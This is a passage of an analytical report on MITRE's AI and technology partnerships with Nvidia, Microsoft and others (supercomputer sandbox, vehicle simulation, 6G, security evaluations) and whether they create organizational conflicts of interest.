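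In April 2026, MITRE (2026) announced that The Weather Company, a commercial forecaster, had licensed the data set to improve its forecasting system. This is the clearest evidence that an outside organization values something made on the supercomputer. The Weather Company (2026) said its researchers had carefully evaluated the data with MITRE, and that it aims to build the first AI forecasting system with 1-kilometer resolution. The announcement does not include the license's price or any accuracy figures. Accuracy matters here because much of the fine detail comes from simulation rather than from instruments placed 1 kilometer apart.

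The license also does not fit well with one of MITRE's reasons for the facility. MITRE says on its *Federal AI Sandbox* page that the machine is for risky projects "where commercial incentives may be lacking". A forecasting company has a commercial incentive to improve its forecasts. But it might not have paid for two months of computing on an untested idea, and MITRE is also using the data with federal agencies to develop wildfire forecasts.

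Ponderosa, a wildfire tool, predicts wind, which can turn a small brushfire into a firestorm within minutes. It supplies detailed wind data to existing weather models, and fire managers can see the results on a map. Trifiletti says Ponderosa significantly improves forecasts but gives no measurements, such as the error in predicted wind speed with and without it.

MITRE and Nvidia have also worked with NOAA on a prototype that is closer to the original aim. Every forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions, and errors in that estimate grow as the forecast runs. The prototype uses machine learning to correct the estimate with observations that forecasters now underuse. NOAA's *AMS AI Presentations* credits seven contributors from MITRE and one from Nvidia, and reports early results showing that the method can improve forecasts. NOAA's summary doesn't mention the Sandbox, so the prototype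 may not have resulted from the purchase.

The cybersecurity model was meant for security operations centers, where analysts search records of network activity for signs of a break-in. Clancy said MITRE would start with an assistant that watches an analyst's work and recommends the next step, then turn it into an agent that uses the analyst's tools itself. One analyst might eventually manage 10 such agents. Open-source models of the time couldn't interpret raw network data, so MITRE wanted to train one that, in Clancy's words, "speaks native cyber". It was asking agencies for data.

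A related project, *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, further trains small existing models from Meta, Google and Microsoft on data from FARLAND, a MITRE system that imitates computer networks. The models generate realistic network activity that people can use to develop defenses, rather than assisting analysts. The work has no clear link to the model MITRE announced in 2024.

The benefits model was meant to turn millions of pages of law, regulation and agency policy into tools for deciding claims faster. The rules at the Internal Revenue Service, Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration, all MITRE sponsors, are complicated and often conflict. A useful test would compare the model's answers with those of experienced caseworkers, or measure how much sooner people get a decision.

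No such results seem to be public for the cybersecurity or benefits model. Nvidia's case study lists "streamlining benefits administration" and better threat analysis "across 190 nations" under results, but elsewhere describes both models as still in development. Manchenton's *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox* reports that in its first year the Sandbox trained foundation models and hosted experiments in these areas, but gives no measurements. The work may be further along, since an agency could have good reasons not to publish details of its cyber defenses. But the public evidence supports only the claim that the machine has produced a large weather data set and several prototypes.

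### The Digital Proving Ground

MITRE and Nvidia's work on self-driving vehicles started from the problem that regulators had no agreed way to tell whether such a vehicle was safe. Crash tests measure what happens in a collision, but a self-driving car's safety depends mainly on the decisions it makes beforehand. The dangerous situations that matter most, such as a child running into the road in heavy rain, are too rare to wait for on public roads and too risky to stage there.

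In October 2024, MITRE (2024) announced a partnership with Mcity, a University of Michigan center that has a 32-acre mock town for testing vehicles. They planned to combine the town with MITRE's Digital Proving Ground, a platform for testing vehicles in simulation. Nvidia describes the division of work in *From Concept to Compliance, MITRE Digital Proving Ground Will Accelerate Validation*:

- **Mcity** supplies the physical town, a detailed virtual copy of it (a "digital twin") and software for simulating traffic.
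- **Nvidia** supplies simulated sensors. Its Omniverse software calculates what a car's cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would detect in the virtual town.
- **MITRE** supplies the platform and a reporting framework that explains how the vehicle performed.

In a typical test, the car's driving software would receive the simulated sensor data as if the car were on a real street. A virtual pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van, and the reporting framework would record how the car responded. Mcity would then repeat the test in the physical town, with real equipment, to check that the car behaved the same way. A manufacturer could rerun the virtual test after every software update and show regulators whether the car had improved.

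The approach depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. If simulated rain affects a virtual camera less than real rain affects a real one, a car could pass the virtual test and fail on the road. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap, and some have cited it as a reason not to rely on simulation.

By March 2025, Mcity was adding Nvidia's sensor simulation to its digital twin and collecting real video and lidar data from the town to check the simulation against, according to Mcity (2025). Mcity published pairs of images showing that Nvidia's software made objects such as a brick wall and a parking meter look more realistic, and it planned to release the real and simulated data so that other researchers could check the match. More realistic images are useful, but they don't show that a car behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real town. Mcity still said that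 developers would be able to test vehicles with MITRE's reporting framework in the future.

MITRE and Nvidia presented the platform as open to the whole industry. The platform could help set the standard by which regulators judge vehicles. Nvidia's software simulates the sensors, and the company also sells carmakers computers for automated driving.

### The 6G collaboration

In March 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a project to design networks for 6G, the next generation of mobile technology, with AI built in from the start. Its partners were MITRE, Cisco, T-Mobile, Booz Allen Hamilton and ODC, a wireless software company owned by the investment firm Cerberus.

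Nvidia called MITRE the "founding research partner". MITRE was to build open services for sharing spectrum, for managing and securing the network with AI agents, and for using radio signals to detect objects. By October 2025 the partners had a working system, which Nvidia (2025) described as America's first "AI-native wireless stack for 6G". Most of them had supplied a distinct part:

| Organization | Contribution |
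|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI Aerial, its platform for processing radio signals and running AI on the same GPUs |
| ODC | Software for the radio network that connects phones to base stations |
| Cisco | Software for the core network, which routes calls and data |
| MITRE | An application that manages spectrum |
| Booz Allen | Applications that track objects with cameras and radio signals, and detect interference |

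T-Mobile's contribution is less clear. In March it had planned to provide research ideas through a laboratory that it already ran with Nvidia.

MITRE's application deals with interference. According to Nvidia, existing systems shut down a whole band of frequencies when they detect another user, such as a radar. MITRE's software uses AI to identify the affected frequencies and blocks only those. For example, if a radar interferes with 10 megahertz of a 100-megahertz band, existing systems would shut down all 100, but MITRE's would keep 90 in use. Phone companies could therefore lose less capacity, and the radar's operators could have less reason to oppose sharing.

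Nvidia claimed that the application uses spectrum more efficiently by "orders of magnitude", meaning at least a hundredfold, but published no measurements with the claim. The gain must depend on how often interference occurs. If a radar operates near a base station for only 1 percent of the day, the older method already leaves the band available for the other 99 percent, so a better one can add very little. Where a radar operates constantly, the gain could be very large.

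Within about six months of starting, the partners showed that their parts work together by making a phone call between two users over the network at Nvidia's campus in Santa Clara, California. The call was an early test of integration, not proof of a 6G network, because the radio and core software were both for 5G and the industry hadn't yet finished the 6G standard. A harder test would be running the system on a busy commercial network with real radars nearby.

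MITRE was Nvidia's customer in the Sandbox, but in the 6G project it wrote software for a platform that Nvidia sells to phone companies. Nvidia said in March that MITRE's contributions would be open, which would let other suppliers adapt them to their own equipment. It is unclear from the October announcement whether MITRE had released the spectrum application or whether the application could run without Nvidia's platform.

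## Whether the partnerships compromise MITRE's independence

MITRE argues that it can work with companies without favoring them because it has no commercial interests of its own. It says it has no owners or shareholders, doesn't develop or sell products, doesn't compete with industry and isn't allowed to lobby. MITRE's *Our Story* promises recommendations "without any conflicts of interest". A consulting firm that recommends Nvidia's chips to an agency might hope to win the work of installing them, but MITRE's FFRDCs can't bid for that work, and MITRE has no investors who would gain from the sale.

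MITRE also treats work with companies as part of its job. In its primer on FFRDCs, MITRE says the centers have a "duty to accelerate the commercialization of technology" they create for sponsors, through licensing, open-source software and other means. Since FFRDCs can't manufacture products, a company usually has to turn their inventions into something an agency can buy. In February 2026, for example, MITRE licensed a system for hazardous-materials teams to Appalachian Unified Aerospace (MITRE, 2026). MITRE's *Form 990* for 2023, its tax return, says its purpose includes helping the private sector as well as the government.

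This duty covers Arsenal, the 6G application and the Weather 1K license better than it covers the Sandbox. Those three pass MITRE's work on to other organizations, while the purchase of the Sandbox's supercomputer brought Nvidia's technology to MITRE. The better defense of the Sandbox is that advisers need experience with AI. Companies develop most of the leading AI hardware and software, and an adviser that had never used any of it would not be much help, even if it were independent.

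### The objection

The case against the partnerships follows from the rules and doesn't require anyone at MITRE to act dishonestly. Suppose an engineer spends two years getting models to run well on Nvidia's equipment. An agency then asks what to buy, and the engineer recommends the Nvidia system because it worked. A competitor's chips might have done the job for less, but MITRE's main AI machine doesn't have any to test. The agency trusts the advice because MITRE doesn't sell the equipment. The competitor, which may have given MITRE confidential data about its products, can't see how MITRE reached its conclusion.

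The government also relies on FFRDCs to check what companies sell it. Frank Kendall, then the Defense Department's head of acquisition, said in an interview quoted in the primer that the department wanted the centers to help make sure industry's products were good enough. That job is harder when the company is a partner, because MITRE's staff might hesitate to criticize software their project depends on, or a company whose executives appear in MITRE's announcements.

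In its primer, MITRE also associates itself with a high standard by quoting a 2009 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that praises FFRDCs for the "absence of even the appearance of conflict of interest". Joint publicity with a supplier can create that appearance even if MITRE's advice is sound.

### Mitretek and MITRE Engenuity

MITRE has tried before to protect its independence by separating different kinds of work. In the 1990s, contractors complained that organizations running FFRDCs had an unfair advantage when they also took on ordinary government work. In 1996 MITRE moved its non-FFRDC work into a new nonprofit, Mitretek Systems, which renamed itself Noblis in 2007. Giving up that business clearly answered the complaint about competition, but it didn't address relationships with suppliers, since an FFRDC can come to favor a company's products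 without doing any outside work.

In November 2019 MITRE set up a foundation, MITRE Engenuity, to work more with companies. Laurie Giandomenico, its chief executive, said that industry now funded two-thirds of the country's research and development. MITRE (2019) described the foundation as a "distinct" nonprofit company with private funding and its own board. Engenuity's first project was the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which had Microsoft among its 13 founding participants and later ran Secure AI.

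The foundation's leadership overlapped considerably with MITRE's. MITRE named three directors at the launch. The chair, former congressman Mike Rogers, was vice chair of MITRE's board of trustees, and Julie Bowen was MITRE's general counsel. Only Bill Coleman, of the investment firm Carlyle, came from outside MITRE. Giandomenico was a MITRE vice president while leading the foundation, according to MITRE.

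The separate company apparently lasted about two years. Impala's *MITRE Engenuity Incorporated*, a profile drawn from tax records, lists it as closed in 2021 after it filed a final return. MITRE kept using the name, and MITRE Engenuity still called itself "a subsidiary of MITRE" in a 2023 press release. MITRE says on its website that its Accelerator division "stewards" Engenuity.

If Impala's record is right, Secure AI most likely ran inside MITRE from its start in 2024, though with private money. The rules allow this because an FFRDC can be a separate unit within a larger organization. But the same trustees and senior executives are then responsible for both the work that companies fund and the advice to agencies that buy from those companies. MITRE still has an interest in keeping its funders happy, even if it keeps the money in separate accounts.

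### Possible conflicts in the four projects

The table applies the three kinds of organizational conflict of interest to MITRE's main joint projects. Each entry describes a possible conflict, not a documented one.

| Project | Impaired objectivity | Biased ground rules | Unequal access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | MITRE goes easy on Microsoft's security products | An agency requires the tests that Counterfit can run | Very little, since the code is public |
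| Federal AI Sandbox | MITRE steers agencies toward Nvidia's equipment | An agency copies the Sandbox's design into its specifications | Nvidia's staff learn agencies' plans while training them |
| Digital Proving Ground | MITRE is slow to report faults in Nvidia's simulated sensors | Regulators adopt tests that suit Nvidia's software | Nvidia learns how competitors' driving systems perform |
| 6G | MITRE favors the platform that runs its application | Spectrum rules assume that platform's features | Partners learn about government radars from MITRE |

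In the last two columns of the table, Microsoft or Nvidia would benefit instead of MITRE, so for most of the table the question is probably whether the relationship weakens MITRE's objectivity. Potential bias is enough for a conflict, but only if MITRE is advising an agency, or is likely to, on something that affects its partner. The partners' announcements describe the relationships but no such advice.

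Arsenal poses the least risk to MITRE's independence because it seems largely dormant and anyone can connect a different attack tool to Caldera. Microsoft's more important financial ties to MITRE are in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense and MITRE's product evaluations.

The Sandbox comes closest to a real conflict of interest, since MITRE's Charles Clancy expected agencies to use it to work out what to buy. An agency could protect itself by telling suppliers what job it needs done instead of which machine it wants. For example, it might ask for a system that can train a particular model within a week, and then compare prices. MITRE could also test competing chips before recommending any, or keep the Sandbox's engineers out of decisions about hardware.

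The concern with the Digital Proving Ground is that one company's simulator could become the official way to test a car. MITRE doesn't run an FFRDC for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, so its influence there is less direct. The best safeguard would be a published accuracy standard that any simulator could meet. Mcity plans to release matching real and simulated sensor data, which would help because other software companies could run the same comparison.

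The 6G work raises a different problem, because two of MITRE's sponsors, the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, operate radars. MITRE may know where those radars work and how much interference they can tolerate, and phone companies would want that information. A firewall between the 6G team and the staff who advise on radars could protect it. Releasing the spectrum application and showing that it runs on another supplier's equipment would address favoritism toward Nvidia.

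Even good safeguards might not satisfy the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), because the sponsor would have to decide that a firewall removes the conflict of interest rather than only managing it.

### Companies that pay MITRE to test their products

MITRE's tests of commercial security software are closer to a textbook conflict of interest than any of the four AI projects. In the ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2019, MITRE imitates a known group of attackers on a test network, partly with Caldera, and records what each product detects or blocks. The vendors pay for these tests, and MITRE also advises agencies that use such products. Vendors paid in April 2020, when MITRE (2020) published results for 21 of them, and in September 2023, when Microsoft was one of 30.

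The program has several safeguards. MITRE publishes all the results and the plans for its simulated attacks, puts each product through the same scenarios, and doesn't rank vendors. Because 30 companies pay, MITRE also has little reason to please any one of them.

However, because MITRE does not rank vendors, they can advertise their own interpretations of the results. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score in 2023, while Microsoft and CrowdStrike also reported 100 percent by counting detections differently.

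Microsoft took part in the ATT&CK Evaluations again in December 2024, as one of 19 participants listed by MITRE (2024), and used the results to promote its Defender product. It withdrew from the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said the company wanted to focus on product development and its Secure Future Initiative, and looked forward to continuing its collaboration with MITRE. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks gave similar explanations when they withdrew in September 2025. The results MITRE (2025) published that December covered only 11 vendors.

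Clancy gave a fuller account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), saying that taking part used a lot of staff time and that MITRE might have made the test too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the tests "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security.

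Some evidence supports Gofman's view. MITRE began counting alerts in 2024 because real security teams can't investigate thousands of them. Techzine reports that some vendors responded with settings designed for the test, which flagged harmless activity and would have overwhelmed a real team with alerts. In 2025 the average detection score was almost 100 percent, so the results did little to separate good products from bad ones.

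The complaints are about the test's cost and usefulness, and none of the three companies that left publicly accused MITRE of favoring a competitor. If anything, making the test harder for paying customers is a sign of independence. Microsoft's departure also suggests that its joint work with MITRE didn't oblige it to stay in the evaluations.

MITRE's response is less reassuring. It planned to bring back the forum for 2026, and Trifiletti writes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that MITRE invited contributors to help shape the next test's design, objectives and metrics. Vendors know a lot about their products, so their input could improve the test. It also gives them a say in how MITRE will judge them, soon after several showed that they could withdraw. MITRE could face similar pressure in AI if a project came to depend on one company's money or equipment.

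### NIST's AI centers

MITRE also runs two AI centers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. In December 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to establish them. MITRE (2025) said it planned to use the Federal AI Sandbox, ATLAS and Caldera in the work, so tools from its company partnerships would support a government program.

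By August 2026 the manufacturing center had started a project that aims to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. The other center is meant to speed up the development of AI agents that find and fix cyberthreats very quickly. NIST wants results that companies can use, but neither the launch announcements nor NIST's August update names any company partners.

The choice of partners will matter because the centers' work includes "technology evaluations". Training a drone-factory model on Nvidia's chips wouldn't by itself bias MITRE's advice, but if MITRE evaluated AI hardware or security agents for NIST, it could be judging products from Nvidia, Microsoft or companies that fund its research. A list of the centers' partners and an explanation of how MITRE chose them would show how likely that is.

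### Open publication

MITRE's supporters can point out that ATLAS, Caldera and Arsenal are free to everyone, including Microsoft's competitors, and that outsiders can check them for mistakes.

Publication doesn't show how MITRE decided what to work on. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, its members propose research projects, choose which ones to join and share the cost. They see results before the public does and can use joint webinars to promote the projects they sponsor. Top-tier members also get a seat on an advisory council that helps set long-range priorities. According to a brochure from the center, companies that support ATT&CK or Caldera through a separate program can have their logo on its website and an annual meeting with MITRE's experts.

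A funder's influence over the agenda can be harmless. A bank that pays for research will want it to cover attacks on banks, and other banks can use the results. The risk is greater when a security company helps fund a catalogue of the threats it sells protection against. ATLAS includes Microsoft's own failures, which is evidence against simple favoritism, but readers can't see which cases MITRE turned down. A log of accepted and rejected submissions, with reasons, would do much to settle the question. The Center's membership agreements would show whether paying members have any say over what MITRE publishes.

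### Buying and publicizing a supplier's hardware

MITRE earns nothing when Nvidia sells another supercomputer. As a customer, it has reason to want lower prices and strong competition among chip makers. It had to buy its machine from some company, and agencies buy from Nvidia themselves without anyone assuming they have a conflict of interest.

The purchase could still give MITRE a stake in Nvidia's success. MITRE has spent money on the machine, and its staff have developed skills and software for it. The Sandbox is more useful to agencies that plan to buy similar equipment, so MITRE benefits if Nvidia remains their usual choice. MITRE has also publicized the purchase as a partnership, which makes it more awkward for MITRE to say later that another supplier is better.

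This is a much weaker interest than owning Nvidia shares, and it would fade if MITRE added other companies' chips. Free services or a discount in return for publicity would make it stronger, and the purchase contract would show whether MITRE received either. An auditor could check whether the interest has affected MITRE's advice by comparing the equipment it recommended to agencies before and after they used the Sandbox, and by looking at whether it considered alternatives. The machine's H100 chips are aging, and another test will be whether MITRE invites several suppliers to compete for its next hardware purchase.

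### Disclosure

The FAR requires FFRDCs to disclose their affairs to sponsors but not to the public, and there are good reasons for this. MITRE holds suppliers' confidential data and works on sensitive government systems. A sponsor can read a contract with Nvidia without revealing the prices to Nvidia's competitors.

But a sponsor that relies on MITRE's staff may not judge MITRE's conflicts of interest strictly. A relationship may also affect several agencies at once. The Sandbox serves all of MITRE's sponsors, so a problem that looks minor to each could be significant overall. The companies most likely to object, such as a chip maker that loses a sale after MITRE advises the buyer, can't see what MITRE disclosed.

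MITRE's public information on conflicts is mostly about individuals. MITRE's *Disclosures* says that all its investigators must follow its code of conduct and its conflict-of-interest policy, whoever sponsors the research, but the page doesn't reproduce the policy. People can email MITRE to ask about a financial conflict involving the lead researcher on a funded award. An inquiry could reveal, for example, that the researcher owns shares in Nvidia, but the process isn't designed to reveal what MITRE itself has agreed with Nvidia.

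The most useful documents would be MITRE's policy on organizational conflicts and the part of each sponsor's five-year review on objectivity. The reviews would show whether sponsors knew about the AI partnerships and what conditions, if any, they set. Sponsors could publish those passages without the confidential data. Until they do, outsiders have to trust the judgment of MITRE and the agencies that depend on it.
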